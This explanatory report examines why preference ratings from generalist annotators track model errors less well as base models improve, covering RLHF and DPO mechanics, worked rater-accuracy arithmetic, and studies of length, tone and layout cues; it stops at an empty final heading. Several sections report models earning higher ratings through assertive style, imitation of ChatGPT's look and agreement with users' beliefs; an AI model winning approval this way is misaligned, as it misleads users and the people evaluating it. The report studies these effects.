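# Why preference ratings from generalist annotators stop tracking errors as base models improve

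## How preference ratings train and rank language models

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these ratings to train models to produce the kind of answer people choose. They also rank finished models by how often people choose their answers.

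Most early ratings came from generalist raters, who were paid or invited to judge answers on any subject without training in the question's field. Expert raters judge answers in a field where they trained or work. The difference mattered little while models made mistakes that any careful reader could see, but it matters more once the remaining mistakes are in a drug dosage or one step of a proof. It is unclear how much a generalist's rating still reflects such mistakes.

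### From one rating to a changed model

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model may not answer a question it is given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives a hand-picked example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the base model GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories.

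Preference tuning trains such a model further to produce the kind of answers raters prefer. Developers can also pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate, and InstructGPT's training began with such demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. But judging answers is easier than writing them. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves. His argument depends on how reliable those choices are.

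*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces worked examples that the AI company Anthropic gave its raters. One example pairs two answers to a user who has a cat, has just got a dog, and asks how to introduce them. Answer A recommends going slowly, in a controlled way. Answer B claims that 70% of households with several pets have this problem, and recommends feeding the two animals side by side at every meal. In a note, Anthropic told raters that B's advice was wrong and its statistics were made up.

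When a rater chooses between two answers, the dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on preferences reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" in this way.

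A reward model turns these records into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Its training rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model gives the slow introduction 1.5 and the shared meals 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the slow introduction is 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

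Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment narrows the gap. If many raters see this pair and 73% of them pick A, the gap that fits best is 1. If they split evenly, the best fit is zero, however bad the advice in B is. The reward therefore summarises raters' choices, and correctness affects it only as far as it affects those choices. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) accordingly defines the reward as a hidden function that represents human preferences.

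Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model replaces the rater. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human ratings. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

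The same paper showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any given reward, the best language model under the drift penalty has a known mathematical form, and one can solve that form backwards for the reward. Apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone, an answer's reward comes out as

β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets how strongly training resists drift. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the leftover term cancels. What remains trains the language model on the ratings directly. Each step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the push is larger where the model's current probabilities order the two answers wrongly. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls this objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. Whether the direct method always ends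 in the same place as RLHF is a matter of dispute (the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* already signals a reservation), but both routes take in the same thing, a list of which answer won.

A single comparison changes a model very little, but Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 for helpfulness alone. After training on that many, a model answering a new pet owner should lean towards cautious advice, provided that the raters chose answers for their caution. If they chose A because it was friendlier, the model learns to be friendly instead.

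### From many ratings to a leaderboard

Analysts also use the same choices to rank models. Suppose models M and N each answer 1,000 prompts, and raters choose M's answer on 731 of them, a win rate of 73%. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula converts that win rate into a gap of 1 between the two models' scores. With a dozen models, analysts fit one score to each so that the predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as possible.

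Leaderboards often express the result in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. Bai and colleagues report that one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. They treat win rates, Elo scores and reward scores as interchangeable, and keep separate scales mainly to distinguish the workers' choices from the reward model's predictions of those choices.

The best-known InstructGPT result came from win rates. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same architecture and size, 85% of the time, a gap of roughly 300 Elo points. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples to put it into an instruction-following mode, the largest InstructGPT model's win rate fell to 71%, or about 155 points. A good part of the original gap therefore came from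 how GPT-3 was prompted, which a single score doesn't show.

Public leaderboards use the same method with volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare two answers and may declare a tie. Lambert reports that in 2026 the company behind it reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. So ratings of this kind are still heavily used, even though developers have moved much of their paid rating work to specialists.

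Like a single rating, a pooled score combines tone, length, layout, helpfulness and accuracy into one number, so readers cannot tell which of them produced a win. Lambert adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. That is a fair defence of the method for poems, but raters in the early projects also judged answers to factual questions on the same scale.

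### Who the early raters were

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, researchers had them flag sensitive text, rank model answers, and write replies to delicate prompts, then compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This screening selected for judgement about offence and harm and for agreement with OpenAI's staff, but it didn't test whether candidates knew any medicine or law.

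Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. About half had an undergraduate degree and 37% a master's, but none had a doctorate. Ouyang and colleagues generally told the contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. The rule is sensible but works only when raters notice that they lack expertise, which can be hard when a fluent answer in an unfamiliar field is easy to read. It also leaves fewer ratings to learn from in the skipped subjects.

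The rating process left little room for checking. To speed up collection, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs for training, but a rater can rank nine answers without weighing every pair. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. It also instructed raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when it collected training data, then reversed that order for its final evaluations.

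Much of this was reasonable for these prompts. About 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 12% were open factual questions.

Anthropic's study of the same year hired crowdworkers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at every turn, and picked one to continue with. The pool was small here too. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and the regular group later numbered around 30. Bai and colleagues vetted workers by spot-checking their writing, because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. They did not filter workers by the quality of their ratings, and later found that the workers' choices matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time.

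Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the comparisons, and the platform pays by the task, which rewards speed. The longer instructions asked workers to fact-check specific claims, but the researchers expected little fact-checking. They observed that workers often chose answers containing dead web links, which one click would have revealed. They say they got their results "without sophisticated data quality controls". Even so, hasty ratings from generalists carried enough information to improve the models of 2022. The workers judged the tuned models more helpful, and the larger ones also improved on a separate test of truthfulness.

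### What it means for a rating to track errors

A rating tracks errors to the extent that a serious error in an answer makes the rater less likely to choose it. Rater accuracy, written a, measures this using only pairs in which exactly one answer contains a serious error. It is the share of those pairs in which the rater prefers the answer without the error. A rater who always avoids the bad answer has a = 1, and one who chooses at random has a = 0.5. A rater who favors features that tend to accompany errors, such as a confident tone, can fall below 0.5, and the ratings then reward mistakes.

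Research papers often use "accuracy" to mean how well a reward model predicts raters' choices, rather than *a*. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training data 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time. These figures would be the same if the raters had missed every factual error in the set. To compute *a*, someone must first establish which answer is wrong. Neither preference tuning nor a leaderboard requires this, so a fall in *a* can go unnoticed in ordinary work.

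This report examines the claim that generalists' ratings become less informative as models improve because the kind of error changes, even if the raters do not. For example, suppose a rater works through two batches with equal care (the numbers are invented). In the first batch, from a weak model, the errors are contradictions and ignored instructions, and a is 0.9. In the second, from a stronger model, they are misapplied statutes and wrong drug interactions, and a is 0.55. A drop in the number of errors would not by itself lower a, which counts only pairs that contain an error. For a to fall, the kind of error has to shift, and the raters must fail to make up for it with more time or better tools.

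Bai and colleagues saw something similar in 2022. One item in a test set written by people asks how a US presidential election works. One answer admits to not knowing, while the other is fluent but puts the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and the votes needed to win at 250 (it takes 270). Anthropic's reward model scored the fluent answer far higher, and its other confident mistakes on the test had the same pattern. This is weak evidence about raters, because the reward model made the mistakes. The researchers also suspected that the bad answer, which they had written themselves, was unlike any of the model-generated text the reward model had learned from.

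Their crowdsourced data bear more directly on the claim. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between two replies became harder. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model predicted the workers' choices less accurately, and its accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. They offer three reasons: good answers may take more skill to tell apart, the dataset contained fewer of them to learn from, and two good answers tend to have similar scores. Only the first resembles the effect at issue, and the measurement doesn't separate it from the other two.

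## How the remaining errors move out of a generalist's sight

Good answers may be harder to tell apart because their remaining errors are of a different kind. A surface error is one that a careful reader can see without knowing the field, such as a contradiction or an ignored instruction. A domain error, such as a dose that suits most patients but not one with failing kidneys, can be found only with knowledge of the field or a long check. Which kind an error is depends partly on the reader. Someone who remembers that the United States has 538 electors would immediately catch the fluent but wrong election answer in Anthropic's test set, while others would have to look it up.

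Under the proposed mechanism, surface errors disappear first as base models improve, so domain errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain, even if they also become rarer. The growing share follows arithmetically if surface errors do disappear first, but that premise needs evidence, as does the claim that generalists miss domain errors.

### Which errors went first

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to mark problems in paragraphs of news text. The paragraphs came from published articles and from base models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-3. Workers sorted each problem into one of ten categories, which the researchers had refined in pilot rounds to match what people without expertise notice. The workers marked about 41,000 passages in 1,300 paragraphs, a total that comes close to a count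 of surface errors.

Incoherent passages, breaches of common sense and statements that workers knew to be false all became rarer in GPT-3, the largest model, while grammar slips, arithmetic mistakes and departures from the prompt had levelled off before it. With the best text-generation settings, GPT-3's paragraphs had as few visible errors as the published articles. GPT-3 seems unlikely to have been as accurate as a newsroom, so it is more plausible that the workers had run out of mistakes they could see.

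Two of the ten categories recorded difficulties for the reader rather than errors in the text. Workers used "Needs Google" for claims they would have to look up, such as where an artist lives, and "Technical Jargon" for text that takes expertise to understand, such as a mention of a photovoltaic plant. They applied both labels most often to human-written text. A model that writes more like a professional might therefore produce more text that lay readers can't check. Dou and colleagues did not establish whether those passages were true, so their data show a decline in surface errors but don't measure domain errors.

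Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, looked for domain errors in programming. They gave the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Checking against the accepted human answers and official documentation, they found incorrect information in 52% of the responses. Of the errors in ChatGPT's code, 48% were wrong logic and 39% were misused or non-existent functions and libraries. Only 2% were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running at all. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its error rate is no guide to current models, but even in its code, few of the errors were the kind a non-programmer could find.

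### What the shift does to rater accuracy

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in every 1,000 answers a weak model makes 400 surface errors and 100 domain errors, and a stronger model makes 5 surface errors and 45 domain errors. The stronger model makes a tenth as many errors overall and fewer than half as many domain errors, but the share that are surface errors falls from 80% to 10%.

Now take pairs in which exactly one answer has a serious error, and let the errors in them follow the same mix. Assume that generalists can see 90% of surface errors and 10% of domain errors. When they see the error they choose the other answer, and when they don't they guess. The visible share, D, is the share of these pairs in which the rater can see the error:

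weak model: D = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

stronger model: D = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Half of the guesses land on the good answer, so rater accuracy is

a = D + (1 − D)/2

which gives 0.87 for the weak model's answers and 0.59 for the stronger model's.

Rearranging the formula gives 2a − 1 = D, so D is also the lead of right choices over wrong ones, as a fraction of all ratings. At a = 0.59, 100 ratings yield about 59 right and 41 wrong, a lead of 18. Over n ratings, the lead grows in proportion to D × n, while the random scatter from guessing grows with the square root of n. To keep the lead a fixed number of times larger than the scatter, n must grow in proportion to 1/D². A drop in D from 0.74 to 0.18 therefore multiplies the number of ratings needed by (0.74/0.18)², or about 17.

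That rule of thumb is somewhat generous, because it assumes equal scatter in both batches, and ratings scatter less when raters usually see the error. If every pair in a batch were equally hard, a majority vote of three raters would pick the better answer 95% of the time at a = 0.87. At a = 0.59 it would take around 80 raters. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which can raise the number of raters needed. If all generalists spot the same tenth of domain errors and none spots the rest, no number of generalists will settle the remaining pairs.

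The weakest assumption is probably the guessing, since raters who can't see the error may go by tone or confidence instead.

### How much non-experts miss

The best-known measurement that bears on whether generalists could realistically see only 10% of domain errors comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

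With four options, guessing alone gets about 25% of the questions right. If people either know an answer or guess, the non-experts' 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers and the experts' 65% to knowing 53%. So 10% isn't absurd, at least for the hardest domain errors. It is probably too low for domain errors in general, because the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find by searching.

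GPQA also bears on Lambert's argument that judging answers is easier than writing them. The non-experts did not have to write anything. The right answer was among the four in front of them, and they mostly failed to recognise it. (A chatbot's answer would at least come with an explanation to examine, which might help or might mislead.)

GPQA is nearly obsolete as a test of models. GPT-4 scored 39% on its Diamond subset when the benchmark appeared, and OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The subset consists of 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so neither score compares directly with the human figures for the full set. But the human figures are not outdated in the same way. A generalist who compares two answers from a current model to such a question is looking for rare mistakes in work that few generalists could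 do.

Kabir and colleagues tested a setting closer to ordinary rating. They recruited 12 programmers, mostly students, and showed each of them ChatGPT's answer and the human answer to up to eight Stack Overflow questions. They could search Google, read documentation and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. The participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers.

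Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong, so about 27% of all comparisons ended in a preference for a wrong answer. ChatGPT had erred on five of the eight questions. If the pairs that participants reached had the same share of wrong ChatGPT answers, and if the human answers were correct, then rater accuracy was only about 0.57. That is lower than the a = 0.80 that the worked example would give for people who caught 61% of the wrong answers. Participants may sometimes have noticed an error and preferred the answer anyway, or the mix may have been different, but a sample of twelve people and eight questions is too small to tell.

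These participants were also not generalists, since all could program. Half blamed their misses on a lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it. The sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a little background in a field is enough to catch the errors.

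Studies with recent models are small too. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, examined replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They gave lay raters a plain-language checklist and asked them to look for endorsement of the user's own account of what had happened and who was to blame. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, as the user may be right, but a counsellor would want to notice it. By majority vote, the lay raters found 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

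Those raters were looking for the behaviour, which raters in a preference task normally aren't. GPT-5.6 endorsed users' accounts more often when instructed to answer as a friend than as a therapist, but the same raters scored the two versions as almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. So the share of errors that raters can find on request may overstate the share that affects their ratings. The clinically trained pair agreed only moderately with each other on endorsement, and the percentage is imprecise because it comes from only 30 instances (the 95% interval runs from 42% to 75%).

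In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patient questions. The physicians separated the models clearly and gave ChatGPT the best marks for accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. Physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of ratings for any model, so they were mostly marking answers down for subtler problems. The two groups' ratings are only loosely comparable, though, because the lay raters were asked about ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice, but not about accuracy. For Gemini, their trust did rise with the physicians' accuracy scores. In an older experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated AI answers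 of low accuracy about as highly as answers by doctors.

The problem appeared earlier in machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared crowd ratings with the work of professional translators who marked and classified individual errors. The two correlated poorly and ranked the translation systems quite differently, so the researchers questioned earlier conclusions from crowd ratings, especially about high-quality systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a likely reason from a study of 11 languages: people without training in translation might not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable.

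The rating method mattered as well as the rater's expertise. When professional translators used simpler rating methods, they also missed the large gap between human and machine translation that appeared when they marked errors one by one. Generalists may therefore miss some errors because they judge an answer as a whole instead of checking it for individual errors.

Non-experts sometimes compare well with experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), attentive non-experts sorted texts into categories and disagreed with the original expert annotators no more than they disagreed among themselves. Presumably the texts contained most of what they needed. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared how long research answers were assessed by experts who knew the topic closely and by experts in related areas. The two groups assessed the answers differently,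 and the closer experts seemed to have more specific expectations about how fully a claim needs support. The amount of expertise needed to spot a domain error therefore appears to vary, and some errors may escape even an expert in a related area.

### What an audit of preference labels found

Missed errors are not the only reason for a bad label. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined a sample of the preference data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Their own annotators judged the pairs again, this time with the option of calling both answers bad. They traced the unreliable labels to six sources:

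- plain mistakes by the original rater, as when a user asked for date ideas besides board games and the rater chose the reply that went on about board games
- subjective questions with too little context to say what would suit the user
- different criteria, for example whether a direct answer beats a follow-up question
- different thresholds for how much a shared criterion matters
- harmful suggestions in both answers
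- misinformation or irrelevant material in both answers

Differences of subjectivity, criteria and threshold accounted for 94% of the disagreements among the new annotators. Hiring experts would do little to resolve most of these, since two people can disagree about travel tips, for example, for reasons unrelated to their expertise. When the annotators agreed that both answers were bad, the reason was harmful suggestions in 39% of cases and misinformation or irrelevance in 36%. The original raters had to pick a winner in these pairs, and Yeh and colleagues suspect that they chose at random or based on inconsequential details. These pairs don't count towards rater accuracy, but they are still used in training.

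None of the six sources is an error that the rater was unable to see, but such errors may still have been present. The answers came from models of 2022 or earlier, when many mistakes were still easy to see, and the auditors could list only the mistakes they noticed. As a second check, Yeh and colleagues had eight highly ranked reward models score every pair. Plain mistakes were concentrated (64%) where all eight contradicted the recorded label. But reward models learn from human preferences, so all eight could easily miss a domain error that people routinely miss.

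### Whether time and search tools would close the gap

Lack of time may explain some of the errors that raters missed in these studies, and it probably does in Kabir and colleagues' experiment. Participants got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or about four minutes for each pair of answers. The researchers spent 216 person-hours analyzing the 517 ChatGPT answers, or about 25 minutes per answer, and they had the accepted human answers for comparison.

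Tools work well on errors that a rater can check by looking something up or running code. A search will usually expose an invented statistic, a wrong date or a nonexistent book, and running a program will usually expose a call to a nonexistent function. Many of the passages that Dou and colleagues' workers marked "Needs Google" would fall into this group. For a rater with a browser and ten spare minutes, a fair number of domain errors are effectively surface errors.

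Tools help much less when each statement in an answer is true but the answer as a whole is wrong. A model may cite a real statute that doesn't cover the case, or leave out a warning the patient needs. Kabir and colleagues found many debugging answers in which ChatGPT tried to fix one part of the user's code when the fault was in another. A rater can confirm that every function in such an answer exists and still miss the mistake. To catch it, the rater has to find the fault in the code, which is what the user asked ChatGPT to do.

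GPQA's non-experts had ample time and access to the open web, yet did only somewhat better than chance. This is strong evidence that search cannot replace expertise on every question, but the result is close to a worst case because its writers chose questions that resist search. The most relevant case for paid rating is one where raters have ample time to find ordinary domain errors. Neither study covers this case, which lies between four minutes on everyday programming questions and half an hour on search-resistant science questions.

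Longer ratings also cost more money. Half an hour on each of Anthropic's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons would come to 59,000 hours, or nearly $900,000 at $15 an hour, the minimum that Dou and colleagues aimed to pay. A large developer could afford that. Suppose that, in the worked example, letting generalists search raises the share of domain errors they can see from 10% to 30%. For the stronger model's answers, D then doubles to 0.36 and rater accuracy rises from 0.59 to 0.68. By the 1/D² rule, the developer needs a quarter as many ratings. But if each rating takes half an hour instead of four minutes, it costs more than seven times as much, so the developer could get the same certainty for less money by collecting more quick ratings. The slow ratings are worth paying for mainly to catch errors that no quick rater would see.

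## What raters judge by when they cannot see the error

A rater comparing two fluent answers on an unfamiliar subject rarely chooses at random, although the arithmetic so far assumed that raters who can't see an error do, and so pick the better answer half the time. The choice can be settled by any of several surface cues, which are features that sway a rater but don't themselves make an answer correct: greater length, a surer tone, tidier headings, more technical language, or agreement with what the user already believed. Following these cues is often sensible, because people who know a subject tend to write about it confidently and in detail, and a rater with four minutes has little else to go on. But a language model can write confidently and in detail about a subject it doesn't know.

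### How a cue can reverse the ratings

Let g be the chance that a rater picks the answer without the error when the error is invisible to that rater. Rater accuracy becomes

a = D + (1 − D) × g

For the stronger model in the worked example, D is 0.18. If raters guess when they cannot see the error (g = 0.5), then a = 0.59, as before. If cues draw them towards the flawed answer, so that g = 0.35, then a = 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.35 = 0.467, and they choose the flawed answer in most pairs. This happens whenever g is below (0.5 − D)/(1 − D), which is about 0.39 here.

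For the weak model, with D = 0.74, no value of g can reverse the ratings. Rater accuracy is still 0.83 at g = 0.35, and it would be 0.74 even if raters fell for every invisible error. The same rater habits therefore do little harm when most errors are visible but can reverse the ratings when most are invisible.

A preference for some cue pulls g, the chance that a rater who sees no error picks the correct answer, below 0.5 only if the flawed answer has that cue more often than the correct one. Suppose that raters who see no error pick the longer answer 80% of the time. If the flawed answer is longer in half of the pairs, g stays at 0.5. If it is longer in 75% of the pairs, g = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If it is longer in only 25%, g rises to 0.65 and rater accuracy to 0.71, so the preference for length helps. The effect of a bias on the ratings therefore depends on both its strength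 and how often the cue accompanies errors, but leaderboard vote counts show only its strength.

Ratings that tend to favour the flawed answer are worse than noisy ones because collecting more of them doesn't help. At a = 0.59, a large enough panel will usually pick the better answer by majority. At a = 0.467, one rater picks the flawed answer 53% of the time, a majority of 101 raters about 75%, and a majority of 1,001 about 98% (if all pairs are equally hard and the raters judge independently). The gap between the best-fitting reward scores also reverses, from 0.36 in favour of the sound answer to 0.13 in favour of the flawed one. A developer can't tell from the recorded choices alone which situation applies.

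The formula still assumes that raters reject an answer when they see its error, which may be too generous to them. If cues affected only the errors raters miss, rater accuracy (a) could not fall below the detection rate (D). But the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study caught 61% of the wrong answers, and I roughly estimate their rater accuracy at only about 0.57.

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined errors that a single quality score does not reflect as well as errors that raters miss. For their first experiment, they collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions) from four language models and human writers. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria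 they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting information in the user's request. The other four kinds showed no effect, but they were too rare to judge, at under 1% of texts. The regression can't show why the penalty for factual errors was small. The people giving scores, who weren't asked to check facts, may have missed the mistakes, or they may have noticed them and not minded much. Either way, other crowdworkers had marked these errors, so a quality score can under-represent even errors that some generalists see.

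The second experiment varied confidence directly. Before each prompt, Hosking and colleagues inserted an instruction that raters never saw. One told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. To vary complexity, two more told it to use either short words, as if speaking to a child, or long words and technical terms, as if it were an expert. They collected 1,500 answers from five models, including baseline answers generated without any such instruction. Crowdworkers confirmed that the answers differed in tone as intended.

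Another group of crowdworkers marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the three researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 answers themselves. They call these labels "expert", but they were not specialists in the subjects, so the labels are more careful than the crowd's rather than authoritative. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of answers:

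| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers marked about eleven factual errors in assertive answers for every one the crowd marked, but fewer than two for every one in cautious answers. The crowd found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

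Three hundred answers split across five conditions leave only about 60 for each, so the difference between the researchers' figures of 20% and 25% could be due to chance. The crowd's figures are based on more answers, so the gap between 7.1% and 2.2% is less likely to be due to chance.

Raters scored the assertive answers slightly above the baseline and the cautious ones lowest. The tone they preferred therefore came with more errors, the condition under which g drops below 0.5. Complexity may have had the opposite effect, since raters slightly favoured complex answers and the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in simple ones. Neither result gives a value for g, because no rater chose between a sound and a flawed answer to the same question.

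Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully remove the problem. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. These answers were off-topic, but there was no reason to expect their facts to be worse. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their detailed marks.

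### Style without the knowledge

If raters reward the look of a good answer, a model should be able to raise its ratings by copying that look alone. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing this. The researchers trained open base models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to other people. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

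Training on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers, however, didn't improve the models' scores on any benchmark the researchers tried, including tests of academic knowledge and programming. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics on Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

ChatGPT's style had transferred to the imitation almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did the same 13% of the time before imitation training, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. GPT-4 classified the tone of 98% of the imitation's answers as authoritative, compared with 57% of the base model's. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT and the imitation both explain the difference between two machine-learning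 methods with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation's is wrong throughout.

The crowdworkers' 70% doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The raters and the benchmarks used different questions, so nobody counted the mistakes in the 255 answers. Ties count towards the 70%, and a rater who liked an imitation's brainstorming may have been right. The imitations also did follow instructions better than their base models. When Gudibande and colleagues used a larger base model, both the ratings and the benchmark scores went up, so the raters did notice some differences in ability. But the researchers had removed programming prompts because they thought crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, and including those prompts would probably have made the raters look worse.

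### Length, layout and tone in recent votes

Both experiments used models that are long obsolete. Most of the newer evidence comes from leaderboards, which have many more votes but no record of which answers were wrong.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's reply with a rival's. A reply 2,000 tokens (around 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the rest were ties, the longer reply won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner. Users also favoured richer formatting and, more surprisingly, replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought, but says that something it didn't measure could explain the link. For example, slower models may give better answers.

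Suppose that raters who see no error also chose the longer answer 77% of the time. Then g would fall to the break-even 0.39 once the flawed answer was the longer one in about 70% of the pairs. That is a demanding condition, and 77% is probably too high, because it comes from unusually large differences in length and some of the longer replies presumably won because they were better. Length alone seems unlikely to reverse the ratings on most subjects, though it could in combination with other cues.

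Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the analysis to tone and emojis, using a language model to sort replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative, though they lost only narrowly to very negative replies, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A calm, factual reply is therefore at some disadvantage regardless of its content. When Arena adjusted for tone and emojis along with length and layout, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that Llama version to optimise for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025).

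Some cues lie outside the answers. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons partway through. A May entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that users in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. If Arena assigns sides at random, the preference for the left is unrelated to errors, so it adds noise that pulls g towards 0.5 but can't push it below that. The same-company advantage could do more harm, because some companies' models make more errors than others.

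Agreement with the user is potentially the most damaging cue, because when a question rests on a mistaken belief, the reply that agrees with the belief is the flawed one. How strongly agreement attracts raters is less certain. It made little difference to the helpfulness scores in Chi and colleagues' study, but those raters were reading other people's conversations. On Arena, the voter usually wrote the prompt, and people may well like agreement more when it is with them.

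### Taking style out of a ranking

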